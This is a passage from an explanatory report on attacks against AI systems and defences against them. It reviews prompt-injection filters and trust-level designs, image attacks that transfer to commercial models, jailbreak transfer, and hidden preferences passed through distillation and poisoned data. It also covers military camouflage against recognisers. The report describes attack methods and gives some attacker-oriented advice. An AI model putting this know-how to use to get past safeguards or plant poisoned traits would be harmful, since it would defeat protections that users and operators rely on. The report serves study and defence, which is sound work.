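The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. It also assumes that the filter is much faster than the model and has no access to the model's weights. The theorem doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but then the owner might as well use the filter as the chatbot.

More importantly, the model in the proof solves hidden puzzles and obeys the instructions it finds. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived, but reply that vulnerabilities in cryptography that once looked artificial have later led to real attacks. That is a good reason not to rely on a filter alone, but it doesn't show that the filter on an ordinary chatbot must fail.

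Stronger versions of the theorem apply when the model shares a secret key with the attacker. No practical filter can then recognise the harmful prompts, even one that runs for much longer than the model. Like the undetectable backdoors built with digital signatures, this requires someone to have built a dishonest model. Another theorem, about filters on the model's answers, relies on answers whose harm no efficient test can recognise. Stopping an agent from deleting a certain folder is a much easier task for a filter.

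### The "Defense Trilemma"

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a program that rewrites prompts before a language model reads them. They prove that it can't have all three of these properties:

- It is continuous, meaning that similar prompts lead to similar rewritten prompts.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It makes every prompt safe.

Suppose, for example, that each prompt has a risk score between 0 and 1, and only scores below 0.5 count as safe. The program must leave prompts that score 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on unchanged. If the program is continuous, its output can't jump at 0.5, so it must also leave a prompt that scores exactly 0.5 unchanged. It therefore lets through a prompt that doesn't count as safe.

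By itself, this is a very small failure. The owner could set the threshold a little below the point where real harm begins, though the program would then rewrite some harmless prompts. So Bhatt and colleagues also prove that the program leaves a whole region of prompts clearly above the threshold when the risk rises faster near the boundary than the program can reduce it. They report such steep boundaries in two of the three language models they tested.

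The theorem doesn't cover most real defences. It applies only to continuous defences, and a filter that refuses a prompt outright is not continuous, because it treats two similar prompts on either side of its threshold completely differently. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude safety training, changes to the model's design, filters on its answers and human review. Their version for a finite list of prompts doesn't need continuity, but it shows only that a program that makes every prompt safe must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one, and so lose information. That loss may be acceptable when the prompt is a request for a bomb recipe.

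The paper is a preprint. Bhatt and colleagues checked its proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, so the mathematics is probably sound. But Lean can't check whether the assumptions describe real chatbots.

### Training on the attacks

Some defences have held up, within limits. In adversarial training, the training program attacks the model at every step and then teaches it the right answer for the altered picture. The aim is to find the weights w that minimise the average of

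max over δ of L(x + δ; w)

where no pixel may change by more than ε. Ordinary training minimises the loss on the original picture x, while this minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of it.

This defence was one of two in the 2018 test that did not depend on spoiling the gradient. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below 47% when each pixel could change by about 8 of 256 brightness levels. Several of the other defences fell to 0% under the same limit. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses this dataset and limit, the best models had exceeded 70% accuracy under attack by 2024.

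That is real progress, but an ordinary model gets about 95% of unaltered photographs right, and these pictures are only 32 pixels wide. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training also becomes difficult with large models and protects poorly against kinds of change the model didn't see in training. A bright sticker could still fool a recogniser trained to ignore faint changes to every pixel.

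### Certified robustness

*Certified robustness* is a proof that no change to the input within a stated limit can alter the model's answer, including changes that nobody has thought of yet. In the most widely applicable method, randomised smoothing, the system adds different random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and gives the most common answer.

A small change to the picture has little effect on this vote, because it is hard to notice among the noise. If the most common answer has a probability of at least p₁ and the runner-up has a probability of at most p₂, the answer can't change within a radius of

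r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose σ is 0.5, and the noisy copies come out as "tank" 90% of the time and "lorry" 10%. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so

r = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The radius is a distance over the whole picture, found by squaring the change to every pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The earlier attack on a simple recogniser changed each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01, which gives a distance of √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1. A certificate with a radius of 0.64 would not cover that attack, even though a person would probably see the same tank.

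More noise can increase the radius, but it also makes the picture harder to recognise. The system also has to classify a great many noisy copies of each picture to estimate the probabilities, which is difficult for a small chip on a drone. Because the probabilities are estimates, the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Other methods give an exact guarantee by following every permitted pixel value through the network, but they take too much computation for large models.

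In *Position*, a peer-reviewed paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn that people expect too much from these certificates. A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. A model that calls everything a lorry would get a certificate for every picture. If an attacker alters a picture before the system receives it, the wrong answer can get a certificate too.

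The usual certificates also don't cover rotating the object or protect against backdoors or stolen weights. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers who can see the certificates can use them to find a working attack, because each one rules out some changes to the input. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

### Denying authority to untrusted text

The most promising defences against prompt injection limit the damage a language model can do if it is fooled. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in 2025, uses two language models. The first reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The second reads the untrusted documents but can't use any tools or change the plan. The surrounding software also tracks where each piece of data came from, so it can block a private file from being sent to an address that came from a web page.

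If the plan is to read a document and summarise it, an instruction hidden in the document can't add a step that forwards the user's files. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their test because their attacks would certainly fail in most of the scenarios.

A system protected by CaMeL can't do tasks in which untrusted text is supposed to decide what happens, such as "do whatever my manager's e-mail asks". Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of ordinary tasks in a common test for agents, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

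*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) applies the same idea with several levels of trust. The operator's instructions have the highest level, followed by the user's request, stored documents and web pages. An ordinary program, not a language model, assigns the level according to how the text arrived, so nothing written on a web page can raise the page's level. When the system combines several pieces of text, the result takes the lowest of their levels. The program allows an action only if the instructions behind it have a high enough level.

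Because there are only a few levels, Shkolnikov could check all 8,729 combinations of inputs up to a certain size, and found none that let untrusted text cause an action. A short proof extends this result to any number of inputs. The guarantee assumes that nobody has tampered with the program, so it depends on the same ordinary computer security as any other software.

The guarantee covers actions but not what the model writes. To protect the text, the system has the model rewrite untrusted material as plain statements before using it. With this step, 94% of injected instructions failed, up from 27%, and 87% failed when the attacks were adaptive. In one successful attack, the model wrote a haiku instead of a summary. The quality of ordinary answers fell slightly, from 77% to 73%. The tests were small, with only 30 scenarios for each adaptive attack, and the paper is a preprint whose sole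 author also designed the tests.

Such a system could guarantee that none of the analyst's fifty captured documents makes the assistant delete or send files, but a document could still make the assistant leave the bridge out of its summary.

### Incomplete or useless?

A defence that attackers sometimes beat can still make attacks much more expensive. If each try costs the attacker $1 and succeeds 10% of the time, a success costs $10 on average. If a defence reduces the rate to 0.1%, a success costs $1,000 on average, which will deter anyone for whom it is worth less than $1,000.

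AISI has measured how long its experts take to find universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. It reported in December 2025 that its experts had found one in every system they tested. However, the time they needed rose roughly 40-fold, from about ten minutes to more than seven hours, between two models released six months apart. The comparison covers only those two models and one area, biological misuse, so it may not reflect the whole industry.

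A state can easily put seven hours of expert work into an attack, but that requirement rules out most people who would have tried for ten minutes. Nasr and colleagues thought even the detectors they beat were worth having as part of a larger defence, because such detectors stop unskilled attackers.

How useful an incomplete defence is depends largely on what the attacker needs. Someone who wants one forbidden answer from a public chatbot can try thousands of times and needs to succeed only once, so even a 0.1% success rate is a serious weakness. An enemy who paints a lorry to fool a drone may get only one attempt, without seeing the recogniser's scores. At the same success rate, they would lose the lorry 999 times out of 1,000.

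## Does an attack on one system work on others?

The last premise of the popular argument is that what beats one AI system beats the others. That could mean four different things:

- The same input fools another model. For example, a pattern painted on a lorry fools the recognisers on two makes of drone.
- The same method works again after adjustment. The enemy can fool both recognisers but has to calculate a separate pattern for each.
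- The same poisoned source infects many models. Several manufacturers train on one corrupted dataset or start from one corrupted base model.
- The same software flaw exists in many installations. An intruder who can break into one server can break into every server that runs the same version of a program.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Nasr and colleagues beat twelve defences for language models, but they chose their attacks to suit each defence, so their result supports only the claim about methods. The KataGo result also supports only that claim, because the researchers trained new attackers against each defended program. The road-sign tests did test ready-made stickers against unfamiliar cars, and most of the stickers failed. The memory bug in vLLM affected servers regardless of which model they ran, but that doesn't mean those models would misread the same picture.

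### Attacking a substitute

An attacker who can't get the target's weights can download or train a substitute, a similar model to which they have full access. They then calculate an adversarial example against the substitute and try it on the target.

The simple recogniser with 10,000 pixels shows how similar the two models need to be. Each of its weights was +0.02 or −0.02, and it gave a picture of a tank a score of +1.5. Suppose the substitute's weights have the same sign as the target's for a share a of the pixels. The attacker changes every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the substitute's score. This lowers the target's score wherever the signs agree and raises it wherever they differ, so the target's score falls by

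10,000 × 0.0002 × (a − (1 − a)) = 2(2a − 1)

If the models agree on 90% of the pixels, the score falls by 1.6 and the target no longer detects a tank. If they agree on 75%, it falls by only 1.0 and the attack fails. The attacker could then double the change to each pixel, which would lower the score by 2.0 but make the alteration easier to see. If the models agree on only half the pixels, the effects cancel out.

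Real models can resemble each other because they learned from similar data, use the same kind of network, or even contain the same ready-made part. Similar data matters most if Ilyas and colleagues are right that adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, cite papers from 2014 onwards on the transfer of attacks between image classifiers. They repeated the experiment with ten networks that had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Image alterations calculated on some of the networks worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the others. Transfer is easier in this setup than in most attacks, because an attacker rarely has a substitute so similar to the target.

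### Leading models misread the same pictures

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, from May 2026, tested transfer to leading commercial models. The substitutes were several public versions of CLIP, a model that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers. It gives a picture and a matching caption similar lists. The researchers used projected gradient descent to change a photograph x until its lists resembled those of a different picture or phrase, t. With k substitutes f₁ to fₖ, they maximised

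sim(f₁(x), f₁(t)) + … + sim(fₖ(x), fₖ(t))

where sim measures how closely two lists match. In most tests, no pixel could change by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels.

The researchers then showed the altered photographs to models whose weights they had not used. In one test, they took eight photographs of well-documented historical events, altered them to match the phrase "fake news", and asked each model five times whether the event was real. In another, they altered photographs of ten public figures so that each resembled one of the other nine.

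| Model | Called a real event fake | Named the person the attacker chose | Failed to name the right person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (3 Pro Image Preview for events, 3.1 Pro for people) | 100% | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | Refuses to identify people | Refuses to identify people |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
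| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | Refuses to identify people | Refuses to identify people |

Making a model give any wrong answer was much easier than making it give a specific one. An enemy who wants to hide a tank only needs the model not to recognize it.

The attack had limits. When the researchers halved the permitted change to 4 brightness levels, they almost never got a model to name the person they had chosen. Pictures with prominent text were harder to disguise because the models could read it, so they allowed a change of 32 levels for pictures of medicine boxes. The researchers also picked suitable pictures by hand, and some of the alterations were visible. But they used only a basic method, and a real attacker could test many pictures privately and publish the one that worked.

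A more elaborate method does better with similar substitutes. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three public CLIP models to alter 1,000 photographs, then tested the photographs on ten commercial models. Their attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average, while six earlier methods averaged between 0.6% and 65.5%. One of those six used the same three CLIP models and reached 36.2%. A low transfer rate may therefore reflect a poor method rather than a robust target.

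The earlier method matched only the final layer of each substitute model, so the altered picture could rely on quirks of that model. Nie and colleagues matched several of the later layers and randomly switched off parts of the substitutes during the calculation. The picture then had to work on many slightly different versions of each substitute, which made it more likely to work on a new model.

The definition of success was fairly generous. The target model described both the altered picture and the picture it was meant to resemble, and the attack counted as a success if a language model scored the descriptions' similarity above 0.5 out of 1. The main tests also allowed changes of up to 16 brightness levels. On six of the commercial models, the success rate was 81.4% at that limit, 67.3% at 12 levels and 47.7% at 8. Giving the target more time to reason didn't reliably protect it. The attack's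 success rate against GPT-5.5 rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with a lot of it.

These two studies are strong evidence that one altered image file can fool several leading models. They are much weaker evidence that a painted lorry could do the same, because the attackers controlled every pixel of the file.

### Why jailbreak pictures transferred so badly

A jailbreak image is meant to make a model answer forbidden requests rather than misread what it sees. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested such images on more than 40 open models that accept both images and text.

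The pictures were *universal*, meaning one picture worked with many different requests to the model the researchers had attacked. But they hardly ever transferred to another model. A picture calculated on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but none of the models outside the group, even those that shared a vision component or a language model with models in the group.

The researchers found only partial transfer, and only between very closely related models. When two models had the same starting weights and overlapping training data, the picture raised the score for answers that were both harmful and useful from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was built for. Further training of the same model also weakened the attack. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, not far above the roughly 30% without an attack. Using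 eight close relatives as substitutes for the target worked very well, but an attacker would need to find or make them.

Gupta and colleagues offer an explanation. They describe a model as

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is the list of numbers that the model calculates internally from the input, and w turns that list into an answer. A second model could rotate the internal numbers and adjust w to match, so that it gave the same answer to every input. Any altered input that fooled the first model would then fool the second as well. But if the attacker calculated a change to the first model's internal numbers, that change would point in the wrong direction inside the second. With H internal numbers and a random rotation, the typical fraction of the effect that carries over is about

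√(2 / (πH))

For H = 4,096, this is about 1.2%, and half the time the effect goes in the opposite direction.

In many models that accept pictures, a vision component turns the picture into numbers and passes them to a language model. Gupta and colleagues think the language model treats text as its normal input, while a picture acts more like interference with its internal numbers. Consistent with this, text jailbreaks they calculated on two such models did work on some others, with success rates from 0% to 100%.

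Attacks through pictures could still transfer, because two models may organise their internal numbers in similar ways. Nie and colleagues found such similarities between CLIP and two open models they attacked. Models probably represent a tank's appearance in fairly similar ways but differ more in how they learned to refuse requests, which would explain why misreadings transfer better than jailbreaks. *Laundering AI Authority* also reports that when random noise was altered to match a phrase about Elon Musk smoking, a smoking figure appeared in the result. The alteration seemed to contain real features of the subject, which other models could recognise too.

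*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a method for making jailbreak pictures that transfer much better, and attributes earlier failures to pictures that fitted the substitute too closely. Schaeffer and colleagues' 2024 result therefore reflects the methods of the time more than any permanent protection, and they never claimed that transferable jailbreak pictures were impossible.

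### Strange strings and ordinary language

Text attacks also transfer to some systems but not others. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used open language models to calculate strings of odd-looking text that also jailbroke commercial chatbots. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5-Turbo but found little transfer to GPT-4. Strings calculated on one size of Llama 2 didn't work even on another size of the same model.

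Newer prompt injection results also suggest that such strings work mostly within one model family. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), strings calculated on a small Qwen model succeeded roughly 25% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models. The rate was below 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Prompt injections that people write in ordinary language can transfer much better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. The researchers then tried successful attacks on other models. Those that had beaten the most robust models worked 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones.

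An attacker who can't test the target should practise on the most robust model available, because an attack that succeeds there is more likely to work elsewhere, though the first success will take longer. Successful attacks on weak models are poor evidence that a stronger one will fail.

### Can one model infect another?

The effects of poisoning can spread when developers use one model to train another. In distillation, developers train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, often to get a smaller model that costs less to run.

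In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model could pick up a teacher model's preferences from unrelated data, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, then train the student on the rest. The student may then answer "cat" more often when asked for its favourite animal.

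The numbers carry a faint statistical signal. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measure it for a sequence r as

G = log P(r | biased instruction) − average of log P(r | neutral instruction)

where P is the probability that a model writes r after a given instruction. If the instruction to love cats makes a sequence 2% more likely, G is about 0.02. One such sequence has almost no effect, but thousands can push the student's weights in the same direction. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, G was only weakly related to the effect of a single training step, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. After 200 steps, the correlations with the accumulated change were 0.77 to 0.85.

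This also suggests why the effect depends on a common base. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher associates the same sequences with cats, whereas an unrelated model may associate them with something else or nothing. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a shared base as a condition of the effect. Liu and colleagues found much weaker transfer between different models, and *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) found that transfer was noisier between model families.

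Even when models share a base, the effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small set of added weights, a common shortcut called LoRA, but not when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the standing instruction at the start of each conversation. In one experiment, a Qwen model's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test used the same instruction as training, but was only about 13% when the test had no instruction. They could not check OpenAI's models in the same way because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

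In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) changed the experiment so that a hidden preference could pass between model families. They told a teacher model, Gemma 3, to favour a certain person, country or religion while briefly answering ordinary questions. After removing visible references to the subject, they trained other models on the answers. A Qwen model then named Ronald Reagan as its favourite in 96% of tests and Catholicism in 12%, and a Llama model did so in 74% and 40%. Models trained on clean answers named either in 0% of tests.

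Ordinary answers can reveal a preference in more ways than numbers can. The teacher that favoured the United Kingdom sometimes used British expressions such as "bin liners", which any language model could recognise. These expressions can't be the whole explanation, because the preference often remained when another model rewrote every answer. Draganov and colleagues tested 11 filters and other data defences, and none reliably stopped the attack.

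However, the attack needed a large share of the data to be poisoned. The main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers, and in further tests the share mattered more than the number of examples. The 250-document study found that the number mattered more for its simple backdoors. An outsider who can only add a few hundred documents therefore can't expect to spread a hidden preference this way, but a supplier who provides most of the fine-tuning data might. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that unsafe habits also passed from one AI agent to another through filtered data, although the researchers couldn't find what carried them.

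A poisoned base model is a simpler way to compromise many systems. Everyone who downloads it gets the same weights and any backdoor in them, so the attack doesn't have to transfer from one model to another. Later training may remove the backdoor from some copies and leave it in others, as the conflicting results on clean training suggest. If several drone makers start from the same free recognition model, checking that model is more useful than testing their products separately.

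### Overload attacks and shared software

There is less evidence on whether the same overloading input works on many models. The hidden puzzles in *OverThink* are good candidates, because any model that can solve a sudoku may spend a long time on it. ThinkTrap searches for new prompts for each target, so it is evidence that the method works on many models, but not that any single prompt does.

The effect also varies greatly between models, as it did with the defective maths problems. A prompt that makes one model write for several minutes may get a one-line reply from another.

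Whether an attack works on another system also depends on the serving software. Fill and Squeeze slowed all three models tested, but all three ran on vLLM with its default settings. These tests don't show that the attack would work against a company's own software, especially if that software enforces strict quotas.

A programming error can be far more uniform across systems than a weakness that models learned from their data. Every server with the vulnerable version of vLLM and the affected feature switched on had the same memory bug, so an attacker could have reused one attack with few changes. The owners could also have removed the bug with the same update. An attack on a learned weakness needs more changes to work on another model, and no single update removes the weakness from every model.

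### When using different models helps

An owner can use several different models so that one attack is less likely to disable all of them. As with layers of defence, the benefit depends on whether the models fail independently.

Buying models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent failures. In the tests by Nie and colleagues, the altered pictures fooled Grok 4.3 in 85.7% of cases and Claude 4.6 in 81.6%. Even if the failures overlapped as little as possible, at least

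85.7% + 81.6% − 100% = 67.3%

of the pictures fooled both. An owner who used one model to check the other would have missed most of these attacks. The three language models in TriShieldRAG also failed together, because all of them read the same poisoned documents.

Using different models helps most when they have different training data and sources of information. For example, a radar could check a camera, since paint that changes how a tank looks may not change its radar reflection. Running the models on separate serving software also helps, because a bug in one program leaves the others running.

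The benefit also depends on how the owner combines the systems. With five independent systems that each fail 10% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A single failure is fine if the other four systems can outvote it. But five systems are worse than one if an attacker only needs to steal a secret from any one of them.

Many products also depend on the same few models. If ten companies build assistants on one commercial model, a jailbreak for that model may work on all ten, unless filters added by the companies block it. The model's developer can fix the weakness for all of them at once, but until it does, none of the ten is an independent alternative to the others.

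### How much secrecy protects a model

Keeping a model's weights secret forces the attacker to find a substitute model, but secrecy alone is not strong protection. The weights of GPT-5.4 and Claude are secret, yet attackers still fooled these models with pictures built using public models.

A model that outsiders can't query is harder to attack. An attacker can try a hundred pictures on a commercial chatbot and keep the best, but may not learn whether any of them worked on a classified recogniser. The attacker's substitute model is also likely to be a worse match for the target. CLIP learned from ordinary pictures and captions, so it may be a poor guide to a recogniser trained on classified thermal images.

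The owner gives up some of this advantage by starting from a public model, as most developers of Ukrainian guidance software did. An enemy who guesses which public model the owner used can use it as a substitute, or fine-tune several versions of it to imitate the secret model. Schaeffer and colleagues got their best results with groups of closely related models like these, although their attacks became less effective when the target was trained further. An enemy who recovers a drone and manages to decrypt its software no longer needs a substitute.

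## What is known about attacks on military AI?

Armies have long used decoys and camouflage to deceive people, and journalists and officials have confirmed that some now try to deceive software too. Public evidence that this works is limited. Laboratory tests have shown that similar tricks fool similar models, and policy studies have used scenarios to explore what a successful attack might lead to. But there seems to be no publicly confirmed case in which an attack on a fielded model made a military mission fail.

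### Tyres on bombers

In August 2023, satellite pictures showed Russian Tu-95 bombers at the Engels-2 air base with tyres laid across their wings and fuselages. Ukraine had attacked the base many times with long-range drones, and was starting to use cruise missiles that find their targets with infrared cameras. Some such missiles compare the camera's image with stored pictures of the target. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggested that the tyres might break up a bomber's heat pattern and prevent a match, but added that nobody knew how well this worked.

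A year later, at a public CSIS event, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" of a change that makes it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane from above. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* took this as confirmation of Russia's purpose, but Moore was talking about models in general and did not mention a missile that had missed. Libertad Digital's *Rusia resucita un truco de la I Guerra Mundial* (2026) went much further, claiming that US officials had confirmed that the tyres confused Ukrainian cruise missiles.

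Matching pictures doesn't necessarily require a trained model either, so the tyres may not have been an attack on AI in the sense used here. Their use has been confirmed, but not whether they had any effect. The same is true of the bomber outlines Russia painted on the tarmac at Engels-2, probably to draw missiles onto empty concrete.

### Zebra stripes on lorries

In late May 2026, pictures appeared of Russian military lorries painted with black-and-white stripes, like the "dazzle" camouflage on First World War ships. The stripes are probably meant for the Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses against supply lorries far behind the front. According to RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, the operator reportedly selects an object, which AI may have flagged, and the drone then attacks it by itself.

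Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the pictures in the training data. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy also expects an unfamiliar pattern to affect the recogniser. Developers can't solve this just by making the model less strict because, as he points out, a recogniser trained on military buses shouldn't start detecting school buses.

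Some Ukrainian analysts, cited in UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны*, disagree. They argue that dazzle paint makes almost no sense against machine vision because navies designed it to defeat optical rangefinders. That isn't a very good argument, since paint designed for one purpose could still confuse a recogniser. The Ukrainian publication Defence Express, quoted in Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026), makes the better objection that a person still chooses the target, and an operator using a thermal camera might not even notice the stripes.

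However, the stripes could help if one operator is supervising several drones and looks mainly at what the software flags, because a lorry that the software misses might drive past unnoticed. Paint is probably less effective once the operator has selected a lorry, because the software then only has to follow it.

Measuring the effect of the stripes would require comparing how often drones find and hit striped lorries and plain ones. Lrytas reports that the monitoring group Tochnyi counted 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May, but that count excludes lorries the drones missed.

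Any advantage may also be brief. Humphreys thinks Ukraine would need thousands of pictures of striped vehicles to retrain its recogniser, after which Russia could change the pattern. Suppose retraining and updating the drones takes r days, and repainting the lorries afterwards takes p days. Each pattern then works for r days out of every r + p, so the share of time that the disguise works is

r / (r + p)

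Moore described a case in which retraining takes six months and the enemy puts something else on the wings the next day. The disguise would work more than 99% of the time. If retraining took one week and repainting took three weeks, the disguise would work 25% of the time. This assumes that every new pattern works perfectly until the update. Training on many patterns might also teach the model to rely less on paint.

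### DARPA's tests

Tests can provide the measurements that are missing from the battlefield. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) to develop defences that would work against many kinds of attack, not only the one their inventors had in mind. Its teams studied why models are vulnerable, built defences and developed common ways to test them.

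The programme's main public results include tools and data for other researchers. Armory runs the same attacks against different defences so that researchers can compare the defences fairly. APRICOT is a collection of more than 1,000 photographs, taken in ordinary public settings, of printed patches designed to fool object detectors. GARD did not find a defence that works against every attack, and its published tests mainly used research models, not weapons in service. Results from research models can be misleading, as the road-sign tests on commercial cars showed.

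A later DARPA programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), is meant to test systems closer to real use. It aims to build a red team that can attack ground vehicles and drones of the kind US forces expect to use within a few years. The team's methods include data poisoning, physical patches and model theft, along with ordinary hacking and electronic warfare. DARPA's public descriptions of SABER do not give success rates against particular systems.

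The Pentagon has also been interested in attacking other countries' AI for years. Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* covers a 2019 conference where Mike Kramer, a Pentagon technology official, said, "We are attacking the autonomy, not just the platform." Shane Shaneman of Carnegie Mellon University argued that an AI system collapses if an attacker disrupts any one of its layers. He said an F-16's engine has some 5,000 sensors, any of which could let in false data. Neither gave an example of such an attack working in the field. Many sensors can also help the defender, who can compare readings and look for one that doesn't fit.

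### The Chinese ship

One widely reported failure of AI in US intelligence does not appear to have been an attack. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported it for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to intercept the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and stopped the operation.

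The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* gives more of CNN's account. A Special Operations Command analyst gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo, including classified intercepted signals and public material. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report, which the military distributed.

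The published accounts attribute the incident to the chatbot's mistake and do not mention an adversary or any tampering with the model or its inputs. The incident is therefore evidence that an AI error can nearly cause a military confrontation, but not that an enemy can cause such an error on purpose. Even that evidence comes from four anonymous sources, and AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying or where it was going.

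Three US senators have asked inspectors general to investigate the incident and the 28 February missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 170 people. The material they released does not independently establish that AI failed in either case, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. The reported problem in the school strike was old data rather than data planted by an enemy. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that US intelligence maps didn't show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school, and that it is unclear whether AI played a role.

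### When public data enters a classified system

An enemy could try to cause a similar error by planting false information. Changing a record in a classified database would normally require a break-in or an insider. An enemy can send fake radio messages for eavesdroppers to pick up, but has to know or guess who is listening. Posting a forged photograph or a false cargo list on a public website is much easier.

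Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* explains why militaries accept this risk. Software that helps commanders make decisions generally works better with more data, so militaries face pressure to combine classified intelligence with commercial and open-source material. Each added source gives an enemy another place to plant false information, and AI makes forged pictures and documents cheaper to produce.

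Mixing sources can also make one false claim look like several independent ones. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a certain ship is carrying forbidden cargo, and a report of such cargo is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds start at 1 to 99, and each independent report multiplies them by ten. After three reports, the odds are

(1/99) × 10 × 10 × 10 ≈ 10.1

This is a probability of about 91%. But if a news site and a commercial database had both copied the same online post, the three reports would be worth only one:

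(1/99) × 10 ≈ 0.10

The probability would then be only about 9%. Software that doesn't trace each report to its origin could easily make this mistake, and so could an analyst who sees only the software's summary.

Shkolnikov's trust levels would help here, because they treat a conclusion as only as trustworthy as the least trusted text behind it. Commanders would see that a report rested partly on public material, even if it looked like ordinary intelligence. But if nearly every report used public material, nearly all of them would have the same warning, and people might start to ignore it.

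The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* also warns that an enemy could flood decision-support systems with noisy data. Without proper quality checks, this data could waste commanders' time and give them a less reliable picture of the battlefield. This is probably the closest military equivalent of the flooding in the popular argument, but it doesn't require the model to learn anything.

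### Are these vulnerabilities new?

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, studied military AI with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist through expert interviews, a workshop and modelled scenarios. It argues that the vulnerabilities military AI creates are similar in kind to existing cyber risks, but that the consequences differ because commanders may come to depend on AI to see what is happening and decide what to do. It considers people more vulnerable than the data, algorithms or computers, since people fall for phishing, make biased judgements and may lose skills they delegate to machines.

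RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, published on 29 September 2026, presents the attacks themselves as a greater concern. RAND Europe carried out the study for the UK Foreign Office, using five scenarios to examine how attacks on AI in armed forces or critical infrastructure could affect relations between states. It found that such attacks may shift the balance between offence and defence in favour of the attacker.

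The European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI enabled military systems* gives a reason to expect this: attacking an AI system often takes less expertise and fewer resources than designing and training one, and making the system more resilient often reduces its performance. The KataGo attack fits this argument, but the researchers behind it had unlimited practice, which an enemy painting a lorry would rarely get. The scenarios are good evidence that attackers could gain an advantage, but they don't show how often this would happen.

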